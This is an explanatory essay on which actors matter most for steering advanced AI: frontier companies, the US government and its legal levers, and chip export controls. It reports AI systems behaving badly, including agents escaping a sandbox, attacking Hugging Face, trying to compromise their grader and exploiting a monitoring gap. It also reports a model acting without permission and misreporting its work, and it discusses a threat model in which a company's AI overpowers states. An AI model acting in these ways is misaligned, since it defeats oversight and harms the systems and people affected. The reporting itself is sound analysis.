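# Which Actors Matter Most for Influencing Advanced AI: Companies, Governments, Researchers, and the US, China and the EU

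## What it means for an actor to matter

Transformative AI usually means artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Several companies are trying to build it, using chips made by other companies and working under the laws of the states where they operate. The decisions of these companies and governments will affect how the technology turns out, and many other people want to influence those decisions. But nobody can try to influence every actor at once. A computer scientist leaving university can join a company's safety team or a senator's staff, but not both in the same year. A foundation that pays for advocacy in Brussels has less to spend on people who understand Chinese policy. Anyone with limited time or money therefore has to choose whose decisions are worth trying to change.

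The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a research survey by legal scholar Matthijs Maas, defines a *key actor* as a person or organization whose key decisions will do a lot to shape the outcome of advanced AI. One example is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A *key decision* is a choice, or a series of choices, that affects whether things go well and is hard to reverse. Putting a dangerous model's trained parameters online for anyone to download is a key decision because the copies can't be recalled. Maas's companion glossary, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), also includes much earlier choices, such as whether to start work on a risky capability.

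A *lever* is a tool that a key actor can use to shape the outcome, the conditions around it, or other key actors' choices. One example is a ban on exporting advanced chips. A *pathway to influence* is a way for someone else to get a key actor to decide a certain way. Maas's pathways range from technical advice for governments to pressure from employees on their bosses.

An actor can be key in either of two ways. A company that delays a model because its tests turned up something alarming shapes the outcome directly. A state that limits the chips a company can buy shapes it indirectly, by changing what the company is able to decide. Indirect influence can reach further, since one law can bind every developer in a country, including future ones. It can also fail at more points. If campaigners want companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release and lobby the US Congress for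 a law, Congress has to pass it, a regulator has to enforce it, and the companies have to do more than comply on paper. Sam Clarke, who mapped the same field in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022), points out that a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. The same law is a lever for Congress and a pathway for influencing companies, and Maas lists regulation under both headings.

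Much of Maas's survey is a map of who might count. In shortened form:

| Group | Examples | Levers it holds | Pathways to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Baidu | Safety tests, limits on access, pausing research | Regulation, rules in the company charter, employee pressure |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Amazon Web Services, TSMC, Nvidia | Chokepoints in supply, limits built into chips | None under a heading of its own |
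| Researchers and industry bodies | The NeurIPS conference, the Frontier Model Forum | Publication norms, benchmarks, temporary moratoria | Guidelines and toolkits, stigma around bad practice |
| States | The US, China, the EU, the UK | Laws, export controls, research funding, nationalisation | Policy advice, advocacy in legislatures, new framings |
| Standards and international bodies | ISO, the OECD, UN agencies | Technical standards, treaty talks, inspections | Experts who take part in drafting or advise negotiators |
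| Civil society and media | Human Rights Watch, the press | Lawsuits, protest, boycotts, investigative journalism | Work with organisations that set the advocacy agenda |

Maas's map does not rank actors, and he says the importance of each one differs hugely between worldviews. He adds that a list of actors and levers isn't enough to decide whom to approach. That decision also requires a theory of change, meaning an account of how a step taken now leads to a better outcome later.

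### Power and the value of influence

Arguments over who matters most often confuse two rankings. One ranks actors by their power over outcomes, meaning how differently things would go if the actor chose differently. The other ranks them by how much a particular person would achieve by trying to influence them. An actor can rank high on one and low on the other. The president of the United States is very powerful, but a letter from a stranger won't move him, and professional lobbyists already compete for his staff's attention. The committees that write technical standards for the EU's AI law have far less power, yet an engineer who joins one may end up drafting a page of the text. Whether that page would achieve more than the letter depends on what is in it and who has to follow it, not just on how powerful each actor is.

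*Tractability* is how much a given effort can change what an actor does. It depends heavily on the request. A company may agree within weeks to publish a safety policy but refuse for years to hold back a profitable product. It also depends on who is asking, since a former colleague may get a hearing when a campaigner would not.

*Neglectedness* is how little effort already goes into influencing an actor, compared with its importance. A thousand people working on AI policy in Washington might be too few, even if ten would be too many for a tiny state. A neglected actor isn't automatically a good target, since others may have tried to influence it, failed and left. Some funders combine these considerations with power in an estimate of expected value, but the terms alone are enough to distinguish the two lists.

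Timing makes influence harder to judge. Maas's glossary uses the term *critical moments* for times when somebody makes a high-impact decision using whatever *assets* are at hand, such as research findings, worked-out proposals or personal contacts. Someone may spend years preparing a proposal that no one reads until a minister needs it, and until then the work looks like a failure.

Influence can also do harm. Clarke warns against policies that turn out badly by constraining later ones. But he thinks that even work on uncertain ideas builds expertise, contacts and credibility for later use.

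Which actors matter most also depends on who is trying to influence them. Maas cites a sketch by Garfinkel of three ways to have an effect: becoming a decision-maker or getting close to one, spreading good ideas that decision-makers pick up, or coming up with such ideas and making them credible. Someone with no patience for office politics may still be very good at working out what a testing rule should require, and that ought to change which actors she ranks highest.

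### Who holds what in late 2026

Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers five of the leading ones: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. All five are American or belong to American parent companies, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Epoch estimated how much compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres) each was using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The model counts in the last column come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

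| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 12 (all of Google) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3 (all of Meta) |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 5 (as xAI) |

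Epoch's staff pick notable models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation. The list is a poor guide to quality. The Chinese company Alibaba had 11 models on it in 2025, more than Anthropic, yet according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic had the best model in March 2026, with a lead of just 2.7% over its Chinese rivals. Such lists also go out of date quickly. Maas's 2023 list of leading developers included Adept, Inflection and Aleph Alpha but not DeepSeek, a Chinese company with four notable models in 2025, though he did leave a space for future developers that nobody had heard of.

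The United States had 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a model can count for more than one country. Companies working alone produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and universities alone produced one.

Private investment is more lopsided. Stanford HAI found that private AI investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure, which Quartz, a business news site, gives as $12.4 billion. This comparison overstates the American lead because private investment leaves out much of what the Chinese state puts in. Stanford HAI estimates that China's government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment vehicles, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and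 2023. Quartz also noted that Google and OpenAI are among the supporters of Stanford HAI's index and that some of its authors work at AI companies, although the model counts come from an Epoch dataset that anyone can check.

Other figures mislead because they measure too little. A count of data centres, for example, ignores how big each one is and what is inside it. The United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany 529 and China 449, but nobody thinks Germany has more computing power for AI than China.

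Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google had the most, around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI explains that Google's chips are split between DeepMind, other parts of the company and cloud customers.

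The medians for the five frontier developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI estimates the world's stock at 17.1 million, so most AI compute was probably used for something other than frontier development, which is also Epoch AI's view. These figures are for December 2025 and are changing quickly. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

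These shares aren't a good measure of influence, and the US government is the clearest example. By Stanford HAI's count, it put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, less than a tenth of what private investors put in during 2025 alone. But the levers that make a government powerful don't depend on outspending anyone. Maas's list for governments includes export controls, licensing and the nationalisation of firms, and no company can use these against its rivals, however large its budget.

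An actor can also hold a resource without being free to use it. A cloud company that has leased its chips to OpenAI still owns them, but its contract and its interest in keeping a very large customer limit what it can do with them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip but has no say in what the buyers train.

Tran (2026) calls this gap between possession and use the conversion problem in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on national control over AI and related subjects. A regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. A state may host a model on its own soil and still depend on foreign chips and updates. A ministry that wants to leave its cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move huge datasets and retrain its people, which leaves its legal authority over the service with little practical effect.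 Tran proposes asking whether evidence of a mistake reaches a body with the authority to correct it, and whether a workable alternative still exists. The argument is mostly conceptual, and Tran concedes that published indicators leave both largely unmeasured, so nobody can rank countries this way yet. The questions are still useful for assessing any actor that holds a large share of a resource.

Even a perfect measure of power would not show which actors outsiders can influence. For example, we can't tell from Google's share of the world's chips whether its management would listen to an outsider.

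### The main answers

Some people hold that AI companies matter most, because they decide what to train, how carefully to test it and when to release it. Others look to the United States government, which has legal authority over most of the leading companies and could control them much more tightly. A third group thinks China has to be influenced as well, since its companies could continue whatever American ones agreed to stop. The European Union's advocates point to its market, which is big enough that companies may apply European rules elsewhere for convenience. Others point to the few smaller countries that host a vital part of the chip supply chain or can broker agreements between larger powers. And some would start with researchers, universities and employees, because companies need their skills to build AI and governments need their advice to judge it.

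Many people hold several of these views at once. They disagree mainly over questions about the future, including whether control over AI will stay with companies or pass to the state as the technology becomes more important to national security, and how fast and by what route AI will develop. Clarke argues that if progress comes in a sudden jump, there will probably be only a handful of high-stakes actors, and most of the value of governance work will come from influencing them. He also thinks that slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising if transformative AI is close.

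The remaining question is how much an outsider can influence a given actor. Two people may agree on who holds power and still take different jobs, because one thinks companies respond to critics and the other thinks they respond only to regulators.

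## The view that AI companies matter most

People who think AI companies matter most usually start with the companies' control over training, testing and release. A government can forbid some of the companies' choices or attach conditions to them, but it doesn't make those choices itself.

Companies make most of these choices out of public view. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life. The company first trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. Employees then use it for practical work. Finally, the company may release it to outside customers. The second stage has become more important now that AI models help build their successors, because a company can gain a great deal from a model it never sells.

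Companies also tend to learn of a danger first. In August 2026 OpenAI ran internal tests on its unreleased model Astra and announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1 the company had concluded in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run those tests without its permission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says that the leading labs understand what they are building better than regulators do.

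But they don't understand it completely, and outsiders sometimes catch what they miss. The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). However, the reviewers needed OpenAI to give them access, and they have not verified its repairs.

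Companies can also react to advances in AI faster than governments can. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. In four years, Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A company can react at close to that pace. When OpenAI found a hole in its security in September 2026, it stopped training its most capable models, made repairs and resumed training within 11 days. Few legislatures could have scheduled a hearing in that time. The same speed makes a company's decisions easy to undo, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a lasting commitment.

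The last part of the case is that very few people make these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Someone who persuades two or three of these people may change how a model behaves for everyone who uses it, whereas changing a law usually means persuading a majority of a parliament.

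### Powers once reserved for states

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political analyst Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, described a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to have. Outside China, they argued, a handful of specialist firms control what AI models can do, who can use them and where. Because these firms guard their algorithms and computing power, only they understand most of what they make. The EU took a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technologies, and AI develops much faster. They concluded that a few private businesses would largely determine AI's course for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers did in Brussels or Washington.

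The two wanted AI companies to attend international summits and sign the agreements, because they thought any scheme without them would fail. Suleyman's own company would presumably have been among those invited. They weren't recommending rule by companies, though, and they called voluntary safety pledges no substitute for binding law.

Some of the powers they had in mind do look like a state's. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that AI firms could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt government rules. Firms could also cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models during a dispute over taxes or content moderation, which would work much like a trade sanction. That threat would frighten a small country far more than it would frighten the United States.

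Epoch AI's figures show that a handful of companies still train the leading models, as the forecast expected, but the part about Washington has not held up. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls (Fortune, 2026). States had begun pushing back before then. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) treats government schemes for "digital sovereignty" as a response to the centrality of private firms. *Digital Disintegration* (2025) traces chip export controls and bans on foreign platforms to states' efforts to confront the power of AI companies. If that's right, the measures that now limit the companies are partly a response to their power.

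Bremmer has since revised his view. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), he looked back at his earlier predictions and described a fusion of technological and state power. To the extent that the two have fused, the choice between lobbying a company and lobbying a government matters less than it seems.

### Could a company overpower a state?

Bremmer and Suleyman were writing about companies that dominate their own field. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, considers something more drastic. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the leading AI company could end up stronger than the government it answers to. Her argument runs roughly like this:

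1. Societies will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers already use it to find and patch software flaws before somebody else's AI exploits them. Auditors may need it to catch AI-run fraud, and police may need it against intelligent drones.
2. For now the top few companies are within months of each other, so no single company's AI is far beyond what the others can match.
3. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months becomes a far larger lead in capability.
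4. At that point neither ordinary institutions nor rival AI systems could defend against the leader's AI. People might have to rely on Claude, Anthropic's model, to protect them from Claude.
5. The company that owned it could then use this dependence against the state, or build weapons that threaten the state directly.

The argument depends most on its third step, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when A's AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. By the time B reaches the same point, A has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed, though it is still only three months ahead on the calendar. If the AI only doubled the speed of research, A would have made six months' worth of progress, and B might well keep up.

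Cotra describes two ways the leading company could use its advantage. It could sell its AI to the army and the police after training it to obey the company's chief executive over the chain of command, which would be like having a government staffed by foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons. In both cases, the danger comes from AI that does exactly what its owner wants rather than from AI that escapes control.

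The argument could fail at several points. Cotra herself says it depends heavily on how fast AI research accelerates. A company could also lose its lead if others copy its AI, and Bremmer and Suleyman noted that AI algorithms are much easier to steal than physical assets. Meta's first Llama model leaked online within days of its debut. Weapons require materials and factories as well as designs, and it's unclear how quickly even very capable AI could obtain the materials and build the factories without anyone noticing. A company such as Anthropic also rents most of its compute, so its compute providers would have to keep the chips running while it challenged their own government.

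The government might also act first. One of Cotra's readers, commenting as Linch, thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely and would also concentrate power. This seems to be the most serious objection, since a government that fears being overpowered has a strong reason to step in while it still can. But it might not notice in time, particularly if the company kept its best systems in-house.

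Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but this would be hard to engineer, and a closer race leaves each company less time for safety. She prefers two other measures. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. Both measures need a third party to check compliance and a government willing to impose them before the leading company pulls away. So anyone who accepts Cotra's argument about the power of companies has a strong reason to spend the next few years trying to influence governments.

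### Who can move a company

An AI company is made up of many people who want different things. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys who might improve a company's conduct. The insiders are managers, workers and investors, and the outsiders include business partners, competitors, the media and governments.

Managers have the most direct control, since they make the decisions and a board committee like OpenAI's oversees them. A board could matter a great deal in a crisis, but normally an outsider with something useful to say about a training run would do better to reach the people running it.

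Investors, by contrast, wanted faster growth in 2026. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Liu (2026), a journalist at the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed reports that OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed with its growth just as the company was slowing its frontier model training. Its revenue had risen by 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. This shows how much executives might lose by ordering a long delay while both companies hope to sell shares to the public, but it doesn't prove that investors changed any safety decision.

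Customers can push AI companies towards safety when a dangerous behaviour also makes the product worse for them. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to lie about what it did. Customers have much less reason to care about a model that works well for them but would also help someone else build a weapon, or about a model that the company never releases.

Employees belong to both groups. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 people in the industry signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. Competitors probably have the strongest influence, and they mostly exert it without asking for anything.

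### What the companies did in 2026

Until 2026, the idea that a leading company would stop its own work for safety reasons was largely theoretical. In July of that year, about 1,200 agents escaped their sandbox while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight.

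In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. It had already paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It now revealed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones to check its safeguards. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

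The company also built a system to monitor its models, meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. The system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Committing that much computing power is better evidence of a change in priorities than the pause alone.

Outsiders had little means of judging the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that the two weeks were already over when OpenAI announced it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause would affect later releases but that he still expected a new model soon. Liu reports that some people online suspected marketing, or wondered whether companies might start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly.

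The second pause followed a smaller incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and resumed on October 1 with internet access cut off. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its own systems, and some of them reached the live internet. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses.

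At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release as the successor to the first Astra. The new version did worse on tests of whether it followed people's wishes. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. These details come from the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI gave up on that version for good but hoped to train later models from the same base.

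Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He may well be right. If so, the decision is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it first appears, since companies often cancel bad products. Holding back a model that customers would have loved would be a much harder test of a company's restraint.

In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during tests. Its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic stopped some of its work for weeks after an alarming discovery and decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

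### What competition does to restraint

A company can catch up after stopping for a few weeks, but catching up after a year is harder. Anthropic had already made a standing change to its rules to reflect this before the summer's pauses, which ended within weeks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and it used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

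A decent argument for it is that if the most careful developer drops out, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer. But a promise of this kind lapses whenever the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. According to Cotra, the leaders have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. It's hard to say when anyone's lead would have been big enough.

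Seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a misaligned swarm of agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to learn much from. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to study and fix their models.

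Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training.

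A company can take only the first step alone. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei wrote that the most effective way to slow down is to regulate all American frontier companies, since regulation would cover those that refuse to cooperate. OpenAI had come to a similar position a few days earlier, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). Altman had also said in August that the entire field would have to coordinate, though OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. These statements are awkward for the view that companies matter most, because the people with the most control over AI development were asking somebody else to control it.

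Antitrust law makes it hard for AI companies to coordinate without help. Holland & Knight warn that under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, an agreement to slow down could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The same problem affects older proposals, such as the one in *Coordinated pausing*, where Alaga and Schuett proposed that frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. An open letter that Fortune described in July also demands a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

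Some critics are suspicious of the request. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to go public. The American Conservative goes further and predicts a cartel, because rules that Anthropic can afford would drive out smaller rivals. It also complains that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, is partly funded by an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Both objections are reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules and choose the inspectors, but neither shows that slowing down is a bad idea.

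History partly supports the pessimists. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls that biologists agreed on precautions for new DNA techniques at the Asilomar conference in 1975. But the biologists were scientific rivals, and commercial rivals rarely hold back. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died.

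Defenders of the company-first view can accept most of this and still argue that a leading firm can influence its rivals without controlling them. After Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027. Companies can also reveal things that nobody else knows. Much of the argument for regulation in the autumn of 2026 drew on the Hugging Face attack, and people outside OpenAI could learn what its agents had been doing only because the company shared its records or let investigators see them.

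However, a company would find it harder to match a real slowdown than a promise about evaluators, because it would lose revenue and perhaps its place among the leaders. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the blogger thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top-level models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. He thought Anthropic could do this because it was ahead. A company that had fallen behind would find this much harder, but a voluntary slowdown would need it to take part too.

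## The view that the United States government matters most

Companies struggle to slow down together, but a government can order every company under its law to slow down at the same time. Most of the companies that matter are under American law, including the leading frontier developers, the owners of most of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Most of the developers' staff and investors are also in the United States. Polyakova, in *How — and who — should govern AI?*, puts the United States ahead of China in every part of the supply chain, though she thinks Chinese investment is starting to become significant.

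Congress could pass a single statute that imposes the same safety tests on OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI from the same day. No company would lose ground to the others by complying. The companies would also avoid the risk of an antitrust case, which they might face if they made a private agreement.

The US government can also hold back companies that ignore its laws. Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips, and Washington can block their sale. It also claims authority over chips made in other countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an export rule from November 2026 requires a chip factory anywhere in the world to have an American licence to hand over certain advanced chips, unless their designer has approved or authorised status. No other government can both regulate most of the leading developers and cut off so much of what their rivals need.

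### What the law allows

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten powers the US government already had over AI and ranked them by how likely the government was to use them for national security. The table lists them in that order, from most to least likely, and adds, for each one, either a limit or a later development.

| Power | Likelihood of use, as judged in 2021 | Limit or later development |
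|---|---|---|
| Research funding | In use, more likely | Private investment is now many times larger |
| Limits on foreign investment | In use, more likely | Since January 2025, Treasury rules also limit American investment in Chinese AI |
| Export controls | In use, more likely | Sweeping controls on AI chips since 2022 |
| Visa vetting | In limited use, more plausible | May stop some spies but also keeps out talent |
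| More visas for skilled workers | Major reform unlikely | A $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visa petitions from September 2025 |
| Secrecy orders | Extensive use highly unlikely | Cover only patent applications |
| Screening papers before publication | Unlikely unless security fears grow a lot | Researchers would have little reason to volunteer |
| Defense Production Act | Unlikely unless security fears grow a lot | Biden used it in 2023 and the Pentagon threatened to in 2026 |
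| Antitrust enforcement | Unlikely for national security | Law and tradition tie it to protecting competition |
| Classifying a whole field from the start ("born secret") | Very unlikely unless security fears grow a lot | Many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional |

The top of the ranking has held up well, but the ranking has held up badly for the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine how the government would apply the Act to AI, but President Biden did apply it to AI within three years. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which wouldn't lift its limits on military use of its models.

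The government's power over a company under the Defense Production Act depends on the type of demand. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, starts with the mildest power, which is to demand information. Biden used it to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights (the trained parameters). The government can also make a company serve it before other customers, and regularly does. More drastically, the president can make a company accept a contract, or set the conditions on which the company supplies a service. Presidents have barely used the power to set conditions since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far it goes.

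A court would probably ask whether the government wanted an existing product or a new one. If the Pentagon demanded Anthropic's model Claude without the usage restrictions in the contract, it could argue that the product was the same and only the terms had changed. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell Claude without those restrictions to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government here. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the order might also violate the company's freedom of speech. The Act is therefore an awkward tool for making AI safer, because a president can use it to make companies disclose their safety tests but could also try to use it to make them remove their safeguards.

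The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed for part of October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts that take priority over other customers' orders. In December 2025 Congress extended the Act by only eight months, to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

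Even without an emergency, the government can influence AI companies through procurement, because it is a large customer and can write its own conditions into contracts. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) lists several such measures, including a memorandum on buying "unbiased AI" and a standard contract clause for language models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". A company that refuses the terms can lose the business and may lose more. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which the legal publication Lawfare argues the statute doesn't authorise.

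Investment screening is narrower. CFIUS, a committee of government departments, reviews foreign investments in American companies, and the president can block them. Since 2018 CFIUS has also been able to review minority stakes that would give a foreign investor access to critical technology. This can keep a Chinese buyer out of an American chip company, but it gives the government no power over an American developer with American investors.

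The Justice Department could help safety by promising not to bring an antitrust case against developers who agree to slow down, although private parties might still sue. Visa policy affects companies more slowly, by changing whom they can hire. Fischer and colleagues thought that admitting more foreign researchers would strengthen American AI but might let some technology leak abroad. The 2025 visa fee made hiring from abroad more expensive.

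The 2021 review did not cover emergency powers or nationalisation. The main emergency law for trade, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a president restrict many dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, drawing on a doctrine that makes courts sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from vague wording. The same doctrine would hinder a president who tried to run AI companies by emergency decree.

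Outside wartime, a president would also struggle to find a statute that clearly allows the seizure of an AI company. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills on his own authority. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. The government can more easily buy a minority stake, as it did with the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

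### Selling the H200 to China

Export controls are the strongest power Washington has used against foreign rivals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports for national security or foreign policy reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules and grants licences. In 2022 it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

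In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months and had built a close relationship with the president. A month later BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to review them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* sets out the conditions:

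- Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use.
- The sales couldn't reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures.
- The chips faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States on their way to China.

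The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. If each chip is roughly equal to one H100, together they would provide about three-quarters of the compute Anthropic was using in December 2025, though they would be spread across many companies.

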